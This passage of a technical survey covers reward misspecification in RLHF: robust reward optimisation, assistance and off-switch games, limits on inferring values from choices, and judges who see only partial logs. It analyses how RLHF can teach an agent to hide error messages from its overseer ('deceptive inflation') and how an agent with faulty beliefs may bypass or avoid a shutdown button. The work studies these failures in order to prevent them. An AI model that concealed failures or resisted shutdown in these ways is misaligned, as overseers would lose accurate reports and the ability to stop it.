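Hahami and colleagues derive their rule but report no training experiments. How useful it is in practice depends on the distribution p, and like the simpler rules, it cannot correct an error that every member of an ensemble shares.

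### Every reward function with a given correlation

A developer may have only one reward model but some idea of how good it is. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) expresses this as a correlation ρ between the available reward, called the proxy, and the true reward. The uncertainty set contains every reward function that has this correlation with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour, with the same mean and standard deviation there for all of them. The policy maximises its reward under the function in the set that gives it the lowest reward.

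To see what the worst member looks like, put both rewards on a scale where the reference policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each member is then ρ times the proxy P plus √(1 − ρ²) times some function that is uncorrelated with P. The adversary chooses that function to penalise whatever the new policy does more often than the reference policy, apart from changes that follow the proxy itself. The policy's worst-case reward is

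ρ E_π[P] − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ²(π ‖ π_ref) − E_π[P]²).

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference policy. For tasks with several steps, π and π_ref stand for how often each policy takes each action in each state. If the true reward is in the set, this expression is also a lower bound on the policy's improvement over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward.

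Suppose the reward model scores A, B and C at 1, 0 and 3. For any ρ between 0 and about 0.76, the max-min policy chooses A 60% of the time, C 40% and B never. If C's true reward c is 0, this policy's expected reward is 0.6, compared with 0.45 for the reference policy. If c is −2, its expected reward is −0.2, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy. The guarantee fails in the second case because the true reward has a correlation of −0.43 with the proxy. In this example, assuming a positive correlation means assuming that c is above −0.5, which comparisons of A with B cannot confirm.

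The algorithm alternates between collecting behaviour from the current policy and updating it using the worst-case formula. It estimates χ² by training a second network to distinguish the current policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. A variant assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. A developer can then see from the worst-case weights which features the policy neglects.

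Liu and colleagues compared the method with occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), an earlier algorithm that maximises a single proxy minus a penalty on √χ². In the language model test, a reward model with 70 million parameters was the proxy and one with 8 billion served as the true reward. The table gives the true reward in each environment, where higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | Max-min |
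|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

Max-min training achieved somewhat less true reward in three of the five environments. For the language model, its improvement was about two thirds of ORPO's. The comparison favors ORPO because the researchers chose its setting using the true reward, which a developer could not do. They chose ρ for their own method by its worst-case reward.

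In return, worst-case reward was generally much better. In the traffic task it was about −268, compared with about −51,000 for ORPO at the corresponding setting. The reference policy scores 0 on this scale, so an exact max-min policy would score at least 0. But the trained policies scored below 0 in all four control tasks, so training had not found the optimum of its objective. The lower bound therefore did not guarantee the improvements in the table.

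The results also depend heavily on ρ. In the tomato task, the true reward was 8.24 with ρ = 0.4 but only 0.13 with ρ = 0.1 and 0.16 with ρ = 0.7, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating ρ from a sample of behaviour with known true rewards, or starting with a moderate value.

### Regret within an error budget

Max-min training maximises the worst-case reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead minimise the worst-case regret. They represent the true reward as a probability distribution over reward functions, because people differ, and allow every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the learned reward. This distance is the smallest average change in rewards that would turn one distribution into the other.

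Expected reward depends only on each response's average, so the set becomes simple. For each prompt, it contains every list of average rewards whose absolute differences from the learned scores add up to at most a budget δ. If the learned scores are r̂ᵢ and the policy gives response i with probability πᵢ, the worst-case regret is

δ + maxᵢ (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σᵢ πᵢ r̂ᵢ.

The adversary can reach this value by using the whole budget on one response. Raising that response's reward by δ raises the expected reward of the best alternative policy by δ, but that of the current policy by only δπᵢ. The adversary therefore does the most damage by targeting a high-scoring response that the current policy seldom gives.

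Suppose the reward model scores A, B and C at 1, 0 and 2. With δ up to 1, the best policy always gives C. With δ = 2, it gives C 75% of the time and A 25%. With δ = 4, which is just large enough to include c = −2, it gives C 58%, A 33% and B 8%. As δ grows, more responses receive some probability, and the policy approaches an even split.

The 8% for B shows a weakness of this set, because A is better than B for every value of c. The budget treats errors in c the same as errors in the gap that annotators measured, so the policy hedges against both.

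Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned scores rank all responses correctly, their regret-based policy earns at least as much true reward as a policy that maximises worst-case reward over the same set. With δ = 4, the worst-case policy gives all three responses equally often. If c is 2, the regret-based policy earns 1.5 and the worst-case policy earns 1. If c is −2, the learned ranking is wrong and the regret-based policy does worse, earning −0.83 compared with −0.33.

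The algorithm modifies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the scores, mainly for responses with a high score and a low probability. A small sample often misses the adversary's best target, so they use a smooth version of the maximum that spreads the bonus over the group. The budget grows as the policy moves away from its starting point and the reward model becomes less reliable. The algorithm has no KL penalty and adds negligible computation.

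One test of the regret-based method used a language model with 500 million parameters and a larger reward model as the judge. The judge agreed with the training reward model on 85.7% of pairs. The regret-based method reached a peak improvement of 1.43 on the judge's scale, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO, 1.00 for an ensemble with a variance penalty and 0.79 for maximising worst-case reward. In this test, the regret-based method did not reduce average performance relative to GRPO, while maximising worst-case reward produced a gain more than a third smaller than GRPO's.

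The advantage disappeared in a simpler version that gave the whole bonus to one sampled response, which peaked at 1.17, below GRPO. Wang and colleagues never trained the policy on the judge's scores, but they did use the judge to set the initial budget and tune other settings, so a developer without such a judge might choose a worse budget. The exact theory also assumes that the policy can set its probabilities separately for every prompt, which a language model with shared parameters can only approximate.

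### An agent that does not know the reward

Robust training uses the uncertainty about c only during training, and the policy is fixed afterwards. Another line of work makes the agent itself uncertain about the reward, so that it can learn about the reward from people while it acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalises this as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ. Only the human knows θ, but both players know its prior distribution.

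Because the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, with no separate reward for teaching or learning. The players also have to interpret each other. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot learns from an action depends on the human's whole policy. For example, silence about C is evidence that C is acceptable if the person would object to any harmful response, but it is weak evidence if the person rarely reads the responses.

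*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this framework to study whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, but the robot is uncertain about U. Being off is worth 0.

Suppose the action is giving response C, so U = c, where c is again uniform between −2 and 3. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. If the robot waits for the human to decide, and the human always chooses correctly, the action goes ahead only when c is positive. Waiting is then worth 0.9 on average, which is 0.4 more than acting at once. If the robot could learn nothing more about c, it could use the mean of c and would act, but the human's decision provides information that the mean leaves out.

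Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the other two options, whatever the robot believes. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot leaves the switch alone because the human would use it only when the action is harmful, not because of a built-in rule to obey.

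The argument for waiting is weaker if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 0.9 − 1.3e in the example, so the robot does better to ignore the human once e exceeds about 31%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. They also model people who make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher. In both cases, the robot has an incentive to wait only if its uncertainty is large compared with the human's unreliability.

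An overly uncertain robot chooses poor actions to propose, so designers cannot simply maximize its uncertainty. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. *Human Control* (2023) proves that agents in assistance games shut down when they should under four conditions, including that the agent knows what the human has observed and that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

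### Treating a written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2017, applies similar reasoning to a reward function that a designer has written down. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, the agent infers the intended objective from the written reward and the setting in which the designer developed it. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, so the written reward is good evidence of the intended objective in those situations but weak evidence of it in others.

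Suppose a designer considers only A and B, and writes a reward function that gives 1 to A, 0 to B and 3 to C. The reward for C has no effect on behaviour in the setting the designer considered, so the designer has no reason to correct it. An agent that takes this into account keeps its prior over the true reward for C instead of believing that it is 3. The agent can then avoid C by planning cautiously, or ask about it.

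The inference turns an unintended choice among rewards back into explicit uncertainty, but it requires a correct account of what the designer considered. If the designer had considered C and meant the 3, the agent would discard useful information.

### When the agent stops deferring

The off-switch result depends on the human knowing something that the robot does not. Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, object that this advantage can disappear. Once the robot has learned all it can from people, they argue, it has no further reason to let them overrule it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes their dispute with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley research group that developed assistance games.

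In the example, suppose observation narrows c to between 0.5 and 1.5. Acting is then worth 1 on average. Waiting is also worth 1 if the human never errs, but only 0.95 if the human wrongly switches the robot off 5% of the time. In the second case, the robot does better by bypassing the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a robot with other sources of information may disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

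Defenders can reply that this is the right outcome if the agent's final belief is correct, because C is then worth giving and switching the agent off would only lose reward. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate in which Milli and colleagues disagree with Carey about whether such behaviour is desirable. Their disagreement is largely about whether the agent's belief will be correct.

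Comparisons of A with B can't identify c or even narrow its range, so an agent whose prior runs from −2 to 3 still has a reason to wait however many it sees. An agent whose prior has a lower bound of 0.5 has no such reason even before the first comparison. Deference therefore ends too early if the prior excludes the true reward or if the agent misinterprets the evidence it learns from.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example with a sign error. An action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming mistake makes the agent use 2 + 52θ. The faulty agent expects the action to be worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the action whatever it learns about θ. When θ is 1, the action loses 50. This happens in 5% of cases, which is enough to make the game's expected value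 negative whatever the human does. Letting the human order a shutdown does not help, because the faulty agent expects no benefit from obeying.

The off-switch theorem still holds, but it doesn't cover this agent, whose beliefs rule out the true reward. Carey argues that a shutdown mechanism matters most in such cases, when other safeguards have failed. In the example, hard-coding the agent to obey shutdown orders restores an expected value of 0.9. But the faulty agent avoids the state in which the button works if it can, and the problem returns.

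Milli and colleagues proposed a check for this kind of error. The agent follows every order for a fixed period, then tests how well its model predicts those orders. If the model predicts them poorly, the true reward may lie outside it, so the agent should keep obeying. Carey replies that this test detects only some errors. For example, it would miss an error about c if no order during that period involved C.

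More recent proposals make shutdown independent of the estimated reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make a simple reward-maximising agent meet a standard list of shutdown requirements in every one of a class of environments where the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its reward. The paper instead ranks separate safety rewards above the task reward, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task.

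These designs address the objection about updated beliefs more directly, since learning that C is good gives the agent no reason to resist a shutdown. But the agent still has to recognise a shutdown command and what counts as interfering with it. In support of a dedicated mechanism, Carey argues that developers could verify one small module more easily than an entire prior over human values.

### Rewards outside the set

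Each of these methods needs an input that comparisons of A with B cannot provide, such as limits on c, a correlation, an error budget or a prior. Its guarantee holds only if the true reward lies in the resulting set, as both robust training methods assume. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the robot's belief matches the distribution U is drawn from.

Widening the set makes this more likely but limits what the method can achieve. If c were uniform between −100 and 3, the robust effective reward of C would be about −95 for β = 1, so the policy would almost never give C, even if C's true reward were 3.

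## Ambiguity that comes from the people who judge

The calculations so far use the Bradley-Terry model, which converts A's 73.1% win rate over B into a reward gap of 1. Without some assumption about how choices depend on values, the same win rate fits any gap, including a negative one. Even unlimited comparisons of every pair would then leave the whole reward function undetermined, not just c.

### Separating values from mistakes

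Suppose three people each choose response A over response B 73.1% of the time. The first values A more and makes occasional mistakes. The second values B more but usually picks the response they like less. The third doesn't care and tends to pick A out of habit. Their choices look the same, but a developer should give A to the first person and B to the second.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and the planner p is the process that turns a reward function into behaviour, biases included. The observer knows the person's behaviour π in every situation, and a pair fits that behaviour if p(R) = π. For any R, some planner fits, because a planner can ignore R and always produce π, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

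This ignorance can lead to high regret. For every policy, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible for any policy and reward function. Suppose there are three responses with rewards between −1 and 1, so the largest possible regret is 2. Any policy must give at least one of these responses no more than a third of the time. If that response is worth 1 and the others are worth −1, the policy's regret is at least 1.33.

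Learners usually escape such results by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the pair. They argue that this preference does not help, because three useless explanations are about as short as any that fit:

- The person values nothing, and the planner just outputs π.
- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and R gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else.
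- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and R gives −1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else.

A short program can run any pair that fits to obtain π, then build one of these three from it. Each of the three is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits. Another short program can reverse both signs of a sensible pair. The reversed pair fits equally well, because someone who pursues R competently behaves exactly like someone who values −R and is just as systematically wrong about how to get it.

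The argument also requires the sensible explanation to be more complex than the useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to believe this but don't prove it. A sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may change their mind. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the result as the claim that the planner and reward together contain strictly more information than the behaviour does.

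That extra information does not settle the matter, because every explanation of behaviour adds information to the behaviour, including the three useless ones. A complicated explanation can also be the shortest one available. If brains contain goals and a process that pursues them, the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might be the sensible pair. The useless pairs would then be slightly longer, since they have to generate the same behaviour first. The argument may also rule out conclusions that most people accept. One could replace the laws of physics with a single "law" that lists every event, yet few physicists would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the real laws.

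The physics analogy works for predicting what a person will do, because any pair that fits is as good as any other. But an agent that optimises R needs the right division between values and mistakes, because R and −R send it in opposite directions. Simplicity does little to rule out the reversed pair. If each extra bit of program halves the prior probability and reversal adds ten bits, the sensible pair is about 1,000 times as likely, but the programming language determines how many bits reversal adds, and even which pair is shorter.

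Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must judge one another's motives using shared "normative assumptions" that cannot come from observation alone. The Bradley-Terry model is one such assumption, that people usually choose what they value more and err most often when the options are close in value.

Evidence about how a person decides can also help. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker than hers, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have inferred from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. Someone who could read the steps of Alice's reasoning might be able to tell which reward function she has, but only if they knew what each step represented.

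### Judges with limited attention

Any simple model of human choice will be wrong to some extent, so Skalse asks how far a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. The distortion depends partly on the size of the reward gap between the two responses. The 2017 work assumes that 10% of answers are random. This assumption changes the gap between A and B only slightly, but it raises the gap implied by a 94% win rate from 2.75 to 4.49. In both cases, the same response still has the higher reward.

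Other errors can reverse the order. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with one that has three unknowns for each pair:

log-odds = η + a × (reward difference).

The reward difference is the one a person would find after examining all the relevant evidence. The attention a ≥ 0 measures how strongly that difference affects the choice. The default η covers other influences, such as the order of the responses, their format or a confident tone. The Bradley-Terry model is the case where a = 1 and η = 0 for every pair. The formula draws on an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of gathering information, so attention is low where the evidence is hard to check.

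The log-odds of choosing A over B are 1. All of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | Attention | Default | r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A is much better, but the reasons are hard to see | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| Annotators like A's format and ignore its content | 0 | 1 | Anything |
| A is worse but looks better | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The same freedom exists with more responses. Suppose annotators compare all three pairs, and the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 3 for A over C. Bradley-Terry gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and −2. The reverse ranking, with rewards of −1, 0 and 2, fits equally well if attention is 1 and the defaults are 2, 4 and 6. In general, any rewards and attention levels fit if each pair's default equals the remaining log-odds. If all defaults are zero, attention can no longer reverse a pair, but the sizes of the gaps between rewards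 are still undetermined.

A prior over reward functions cannot settle the choice, because these explanations all assign the same likelihood to any given dataset. A developer who initially thinks the first row of the table is four times as likely as the last will still think so after a million labels. A larger network can estimate the log-odds more precisely, but it can't separate them into their three parts.

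Comparisons with C may therefore fail to identify its reward, c. Suppose C hides a mistake, its true reward is −2, and annotators split evenly when they compare it with B. Bradley-Terry then gives c = 0. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard to judge because the responses are close in value from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden. If nobody notices the mistake, attention to it is zero and the even split provides no information about c. The developer is worse off in one respect, because c now seems known.

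Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when most annotators prefer the better option in every pair. Suppose F, G and H have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. F beats each of the others 59.9% of the time, while G beats H 88.1% of the time because that difference is easy to see. If annotators compare each pair equally often, G has a higher average win rate than F, 64.1% against 59.9%, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks G first.

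The data show the problem in this case, because under Bradley-Terry, log-odds add up to zero around any loop of comparisons. Here they are 0.4 from F to G, 2 from G to H and −0.4 from H back to F, which adds up to 2. The problem can't be detected this way if each response has a fixed surface appeal that shifts all its comparisons equally, because Bradley-Terry then fits perfectly, and the learned reward is true reward plus surface appeal.

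Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two language models. In 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models, loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). This is good evidence that no single list of scores fits the votes exactly, though the misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison. The result is only weak evidence about attention, because combining different voters and prompts can also create loops.

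### Judges who see only part of what happened

Some of the relevant evidence may never reach the judge, however attentive they are. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study people who judge an AI agent from an incomplete record of its work. The person sees an observation o, forms a belief about which sequences of events could have produced it, and averages their returns:

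apparent return of o = sum over sequences s of P(s | o) × G(s).

Here G(s) is the true return and P(s | o) is the person's belief. The person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but with apparent returns in place of true ones. Ordinary RLHF treats the apparent returns as true, so with unlimited data it learns how good each outcome looks to the person.

In the main example, an agent working in a computer terminal has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The person judging it sees only the log. Installing both earns 11, and stopping after the drivers earns 1. A failed CUDA installation earns −4 if the error appears in the log and −4 − r if the agent suppresses the error message, where r is how much the person dislikes concealment. The calculations here use r = 1.

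If a log shows only the drivers, either the agent stopped there or it hid a failure. If the person assigns probability q to a hidden failure, the apparent return is 1 − 6q. A hidden failure therefore looks better than a visible one whenever q is below 5/6, or 5/(5 + r) in general. The table gives average returns for two combinations of success rate and suspicion.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return, 50% success | Apparent return, q = 50% | True return, 10% success | Apparent return, q = 90% |
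|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With 50% success and moderate suspicion, RLHF trains the agent to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Compared with the policy that has the highest true return, the learned policy has a higher apparent return, and the person overestimates its results by more on average. With 10% success and high suspicion, the best policy is to stop, but stopping looks like a cover-up. RLHF instead trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the person can then tell from the log that it hid nothing. This is overjustification, in which the person underestimates the learned policy's results by less than the best policy's, but the learned policy earns less true return.

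If what happened fully determines the record, at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF prefers a policy that is truly worse. A policy's apparent return equals its true return plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If apparent return rises while true return falls, the average overestimate must have grown or the average underestimate must have shrunk.

A learner that knew the person's beliefs could try to correct for them, but it still could not detect any change in the returns that averages to zero under those beliefs for every observation. Suppose the log shows that CUDA installed successfully, and the person thinks error messages were equally likely to be on or off. The person's choices determine only the average return of the two cases, which is 11. Returns of 1 with messages on and 21 with messages off fit those choices equally well, and an agent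 that optimised them would suppress error messages.

Sometimes no such ambiguity remains. In a second example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a Python library, and a successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message. A log showing only Python could therefore mean that the agent stopped there or that it also installed NumPy successfully. But returns are sums of rewards for individual states, and the sequences with unambiguous logs determine the return of stopping after Python. Together with the average, this gives the return of the silent success. In such cases, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the returns.

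Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner with simulated judges in four settings. Ordinary RLHF learned the wrong policy in all four, while the learner that knew the judge's beliefs got three right. Ambiguity remained in two settings, where the result depended on how training broke the tie. In one, the agent learned the right policy, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck, and in the other it still suppressed errors.

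These results assume that people average returns over every possible sequence of events, which nobody does when judging a log of thousands of lines. They also assume that someone can write down the judge's beliefs. Both assumptions make the correction harder to apply in practice than in the examples.

### Judges who disagree

A 73.1% win rate may also combine people with different values. The same rate would result if every annotator picked A 73.1% of the time, if 73.1% of them always picked A and the rest always picked B, or if 46.2% always picked A and the other 53.8% had no preference and flipped a coin because the form requires an answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices determine only the average direction of preference, not how much of the disagreement is stable or how many people had no preference.

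Raheja and Pochhi credit Qin and colleagues with showing that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Pairwise choices cannot identify the average reward either. Suppose three quarters of people prefer A by 3.65 and one quarter prefer B by 20. A wins 73.1% of comparisons, even though B's average reward is 2.3 higher. This can happen because someone who prefers B by 20 picks it almost every time, but so does someone who prefers it by 10, so their votes barely reflect the difference.

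The average is still a natural target for a policy that must serve everyone. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) consider rules for combining the rewards of different types of people into one reward. Each type's choices determine its rewards only up to a constant, so the combined ranking should not depend on those constants. They prove that, under weak conditions, the only rules that meet this requirement are weighted sums of the types' rewards, plus a constant.

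Maximising the reward of the worst-off type, for example, can select a different option after a change in rewards that leaves every type's choices the same. Suppose one type values A at 3 and B at 1, and another values A at 0 and B at 1. The lowest reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, so the rule selects B. Adding 10 to both of the second type's rewards changes none of its choices, but the lowest rewards become 3 for A and 1 for B, so the rule selects A. Maximising the average reward selects A in both cases.

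The average is the weighted sum that gives each person equal weight. But a group that answers more consistently has larger gaps between its fitted rewards, so it influences the average more, even if its preferences are no stronger.

DPO does not maximise this average reward, even with unlimited data. It fits one set of rewards to the population's win rates, but averaging several people's choice probabilities generally does not give the choice probability of a person with their average reward. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's implicit rewards, like the scores of ordinary reward models, rank responses by average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count.

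Suppose a third of users score long summaries 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. Another third score short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The rest score medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. Yet medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the others, so DPO ranks them first. That lead is so small that with β = 1 the policy would hardly change. Without a KL penalty, a policy trained on such rewards would give everyone medium summaries.

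The ranking also depends on which responses the developer collects. Suppose there are two equally large types, and one gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4 while the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, at 5. DPO ranks it top if the third response makes up 2% of the dataset, but ranks the first response top if the third makes up 4%. Near-duplicate responses exposed the same weakness earlier. Knowing the types would not completely fix DPO. Shirali and colleagues prove that even if every type labelled every pair, a loss that trains the policy directly must ignore the pairs on which types disagree to find the right policy with unlimited data.

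### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses distortion, a term from voting theory, to measure the utility lost to disagreement. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the learned policy, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 5 means that people might get, on average, only a fifth of the utility they could have had.

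Each person assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses x over y with probability σ(b(u(x) − u(y))). The number b measures how sharply choices follow utilities. Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. When b is small, choice probabilities change almost linearly with differences in utility, so win rates reflect average utility well. When b is large, people nearly always pick what they prefer, so a weak preference counts almost as much as a strong one.

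For instance, let b = 10. Suppose 70% of people give A a utility of 0.1 and B a utility of 0, while the other 30% give A a utility of 0 and B a utility of 1. A wins 51.2% of comparisons, so a method that follows the majority chooses A. But A's average utility is 0.07, while B's is 0.30, about 4.3 times as high.

Nash learning from human feedback compares policies directly instead of using a reward model. Two policies each give a response, and the population's win rates determine the expected margin between them. The method chooses the policy with the best margin against whichever policy does best against it. In the example, it also chooses A. The table gives the distortion for large b and unlimited comparisons.

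| Method | No limit on distance from the reference policy | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about b, at most a constant times b² | Can grow exponentially with b, or have no upper bound at all |
| Nash learning | About b/2 | About b/2 |
| Best possible guarantee with one comparison per person | About b/2 | About b/2 |

With a KL limit, the benchmark is the best policy within the same limit. RLHF's distortion can be unbounded if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, but Nash learning keeps its guarantee however developers choose the pairs. If each person supplies one comparison, no method has a better worst-case guarantee than Nash learning.

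These are worst-case results, so they do not show that Nash learning gives users more utility on typical data. They also assume that annotators eventually compare every pair of responses, which leaves out the problem with c. The theoretical case for Nash learning is clearest when people disagree strongly and the policy must stay close to the reference policy.

### What more labels can and cannot fix

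More labels of the same kind reduce sampling error. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of A's win rate is about 1.4 percentage points, and with 100,000 it is about 0.14. If there is no default and the developer knows the attention level, more labels can also make up for low attention, but not for zero attention. Under Xing's bound, telling whether a reward difference is 1 or −1 with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 labels if attention is 1, about 324 if it is 0.1 and about 32,400 if it is 0.01.

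Measuring win rates more precisely does not solve the other problems in this section, which concern what the win rates mean. If people see only the log, collecting more of their judgements would only show more precisely how good a hidden failure looks. More anonymous votes would not show whether a minority feels strongly. If two explanations predict the same win rates, any test based only on those labels has at least a 50% chance of error under one of them.

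Saravanan and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which a developer must decide how to handle disagreement. The developer should average it away if it is noise, personalise the responses if people have stable differences, and ask for more information if many had no clear preference. They gave all three situations the same win rates, and a rule that used only anonymous labels did little better than guessing, even with 512 labels per question.

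## Which further data would narrow the set of rewards

In the three-response example, comparing A with C would narrow the set of rewards more than any number of further labels on A and B. Suppose 100 judges compare A with C, and 40 prefer C. The log-odds are log(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41, which puts c at about 0.6. With n judges and a win rate of p, the standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(np(1 − p)), or 0.20 here. The 95% confidence interval for c is therefore about 0.2 to 1.0, which is just narrow enough to favour A over C.

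A million more comparisons of A with B would reduce the standard error of their gap to about 0.002, but c could still be anywhere from −2 to 3. Comparing C with B would be almost as useful as comparing it with A, because either comparison connects C to the graph.

The closer the responses are, the more judges it takes to tell them apart. Distinguishing a gap of g from zero takes roughly 15/g² judges, or about 100 for a gap of 0.4 and 1,500 for a gap of 0.1. But choosing the wrong response loses only g, so a developer can stop adding judges once the possible loss is small enough.

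These calculations assume the Bradley-Terry model and judges who notice what matters about C. If C contains a mistake that the judges miss, the interval will be just as narrow but in the wrong place.

### Comparing what the policy now produces

With a real language model, nobody can list all the responses annotators have missed. A developer can instead sample from the policy and choose informative pairs, which researchers call active collection. Choosing pairs requires fewer labels than drawing them at random. Only 9% of random pairs from the reference policy compare A with C, so getting 100 such comparisons would require labeling about 1,100 random pairs.

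One round of collection is not enough, because training changes which responses are common. Suppose c is 0.6 and the reference policy gives a fourth response, D, one time in a thousand. The reward model wrongly scores D at 3. Among a thousand random pairs from the reference policy, about two would include D. After training with β = 0.5, the policy gives D about 9% of the time, so about 170 of a thousand new pairs would include it. Annotators can then correct D's score, but retraining may make some other overrated response common. This is why Christiano and colleagues kept sending people new clips throughout training.

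Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, analyse a similar problem, in which a policy exploits errors in a learned simulator. They model it as a game in which one player looks for the policy whose value the simulator predicts least accurately, and the other corrects the simulator. They prove that finding this policy is a reinforcement learning problem, with the simulator's error at each step as the reward, and that their procedure for choosing new data converges. In control tasks, the procedure reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

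Dann and colleagues name reward hacking in RLHF as another application. The analogy is imperfect because a developer can check a simulator's prediction against what happens next, whereas RLHF relies on people's judgements. Sampling also misses very rare responses. If the policy gives a response one time in a million, a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of missing it, although some user may well see it after release.

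### Labels with more than two answers

Developers can also collect finer answers than a binary choice. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) turns each answer into a number z, such as 1 for "better", 0.5 for "same" and 0 for "worse", and uses z in place of the win rate in the Bradley-Terry loss. It assumes that the average z equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. Because the loss is linear in z, every reward function then has the same expected loss with finer answers as with binary ones, so with unlimited data both kinds of answer identify the same reward gaps.

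Finer answers can reach the same precision with fewer labels. A's true win rate over B is 73.1%. In the best case, where judges use only the closest available answer on either side of that figure, about 320 labels with three possible answers, or about 22 with five, would be as precise as 1,000 binary labels. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, finer answers made reward models more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and including some tied pairs also helped. The Llama 3 developers report that they collected four strengths of preference, merged the top two and discarded the rest.

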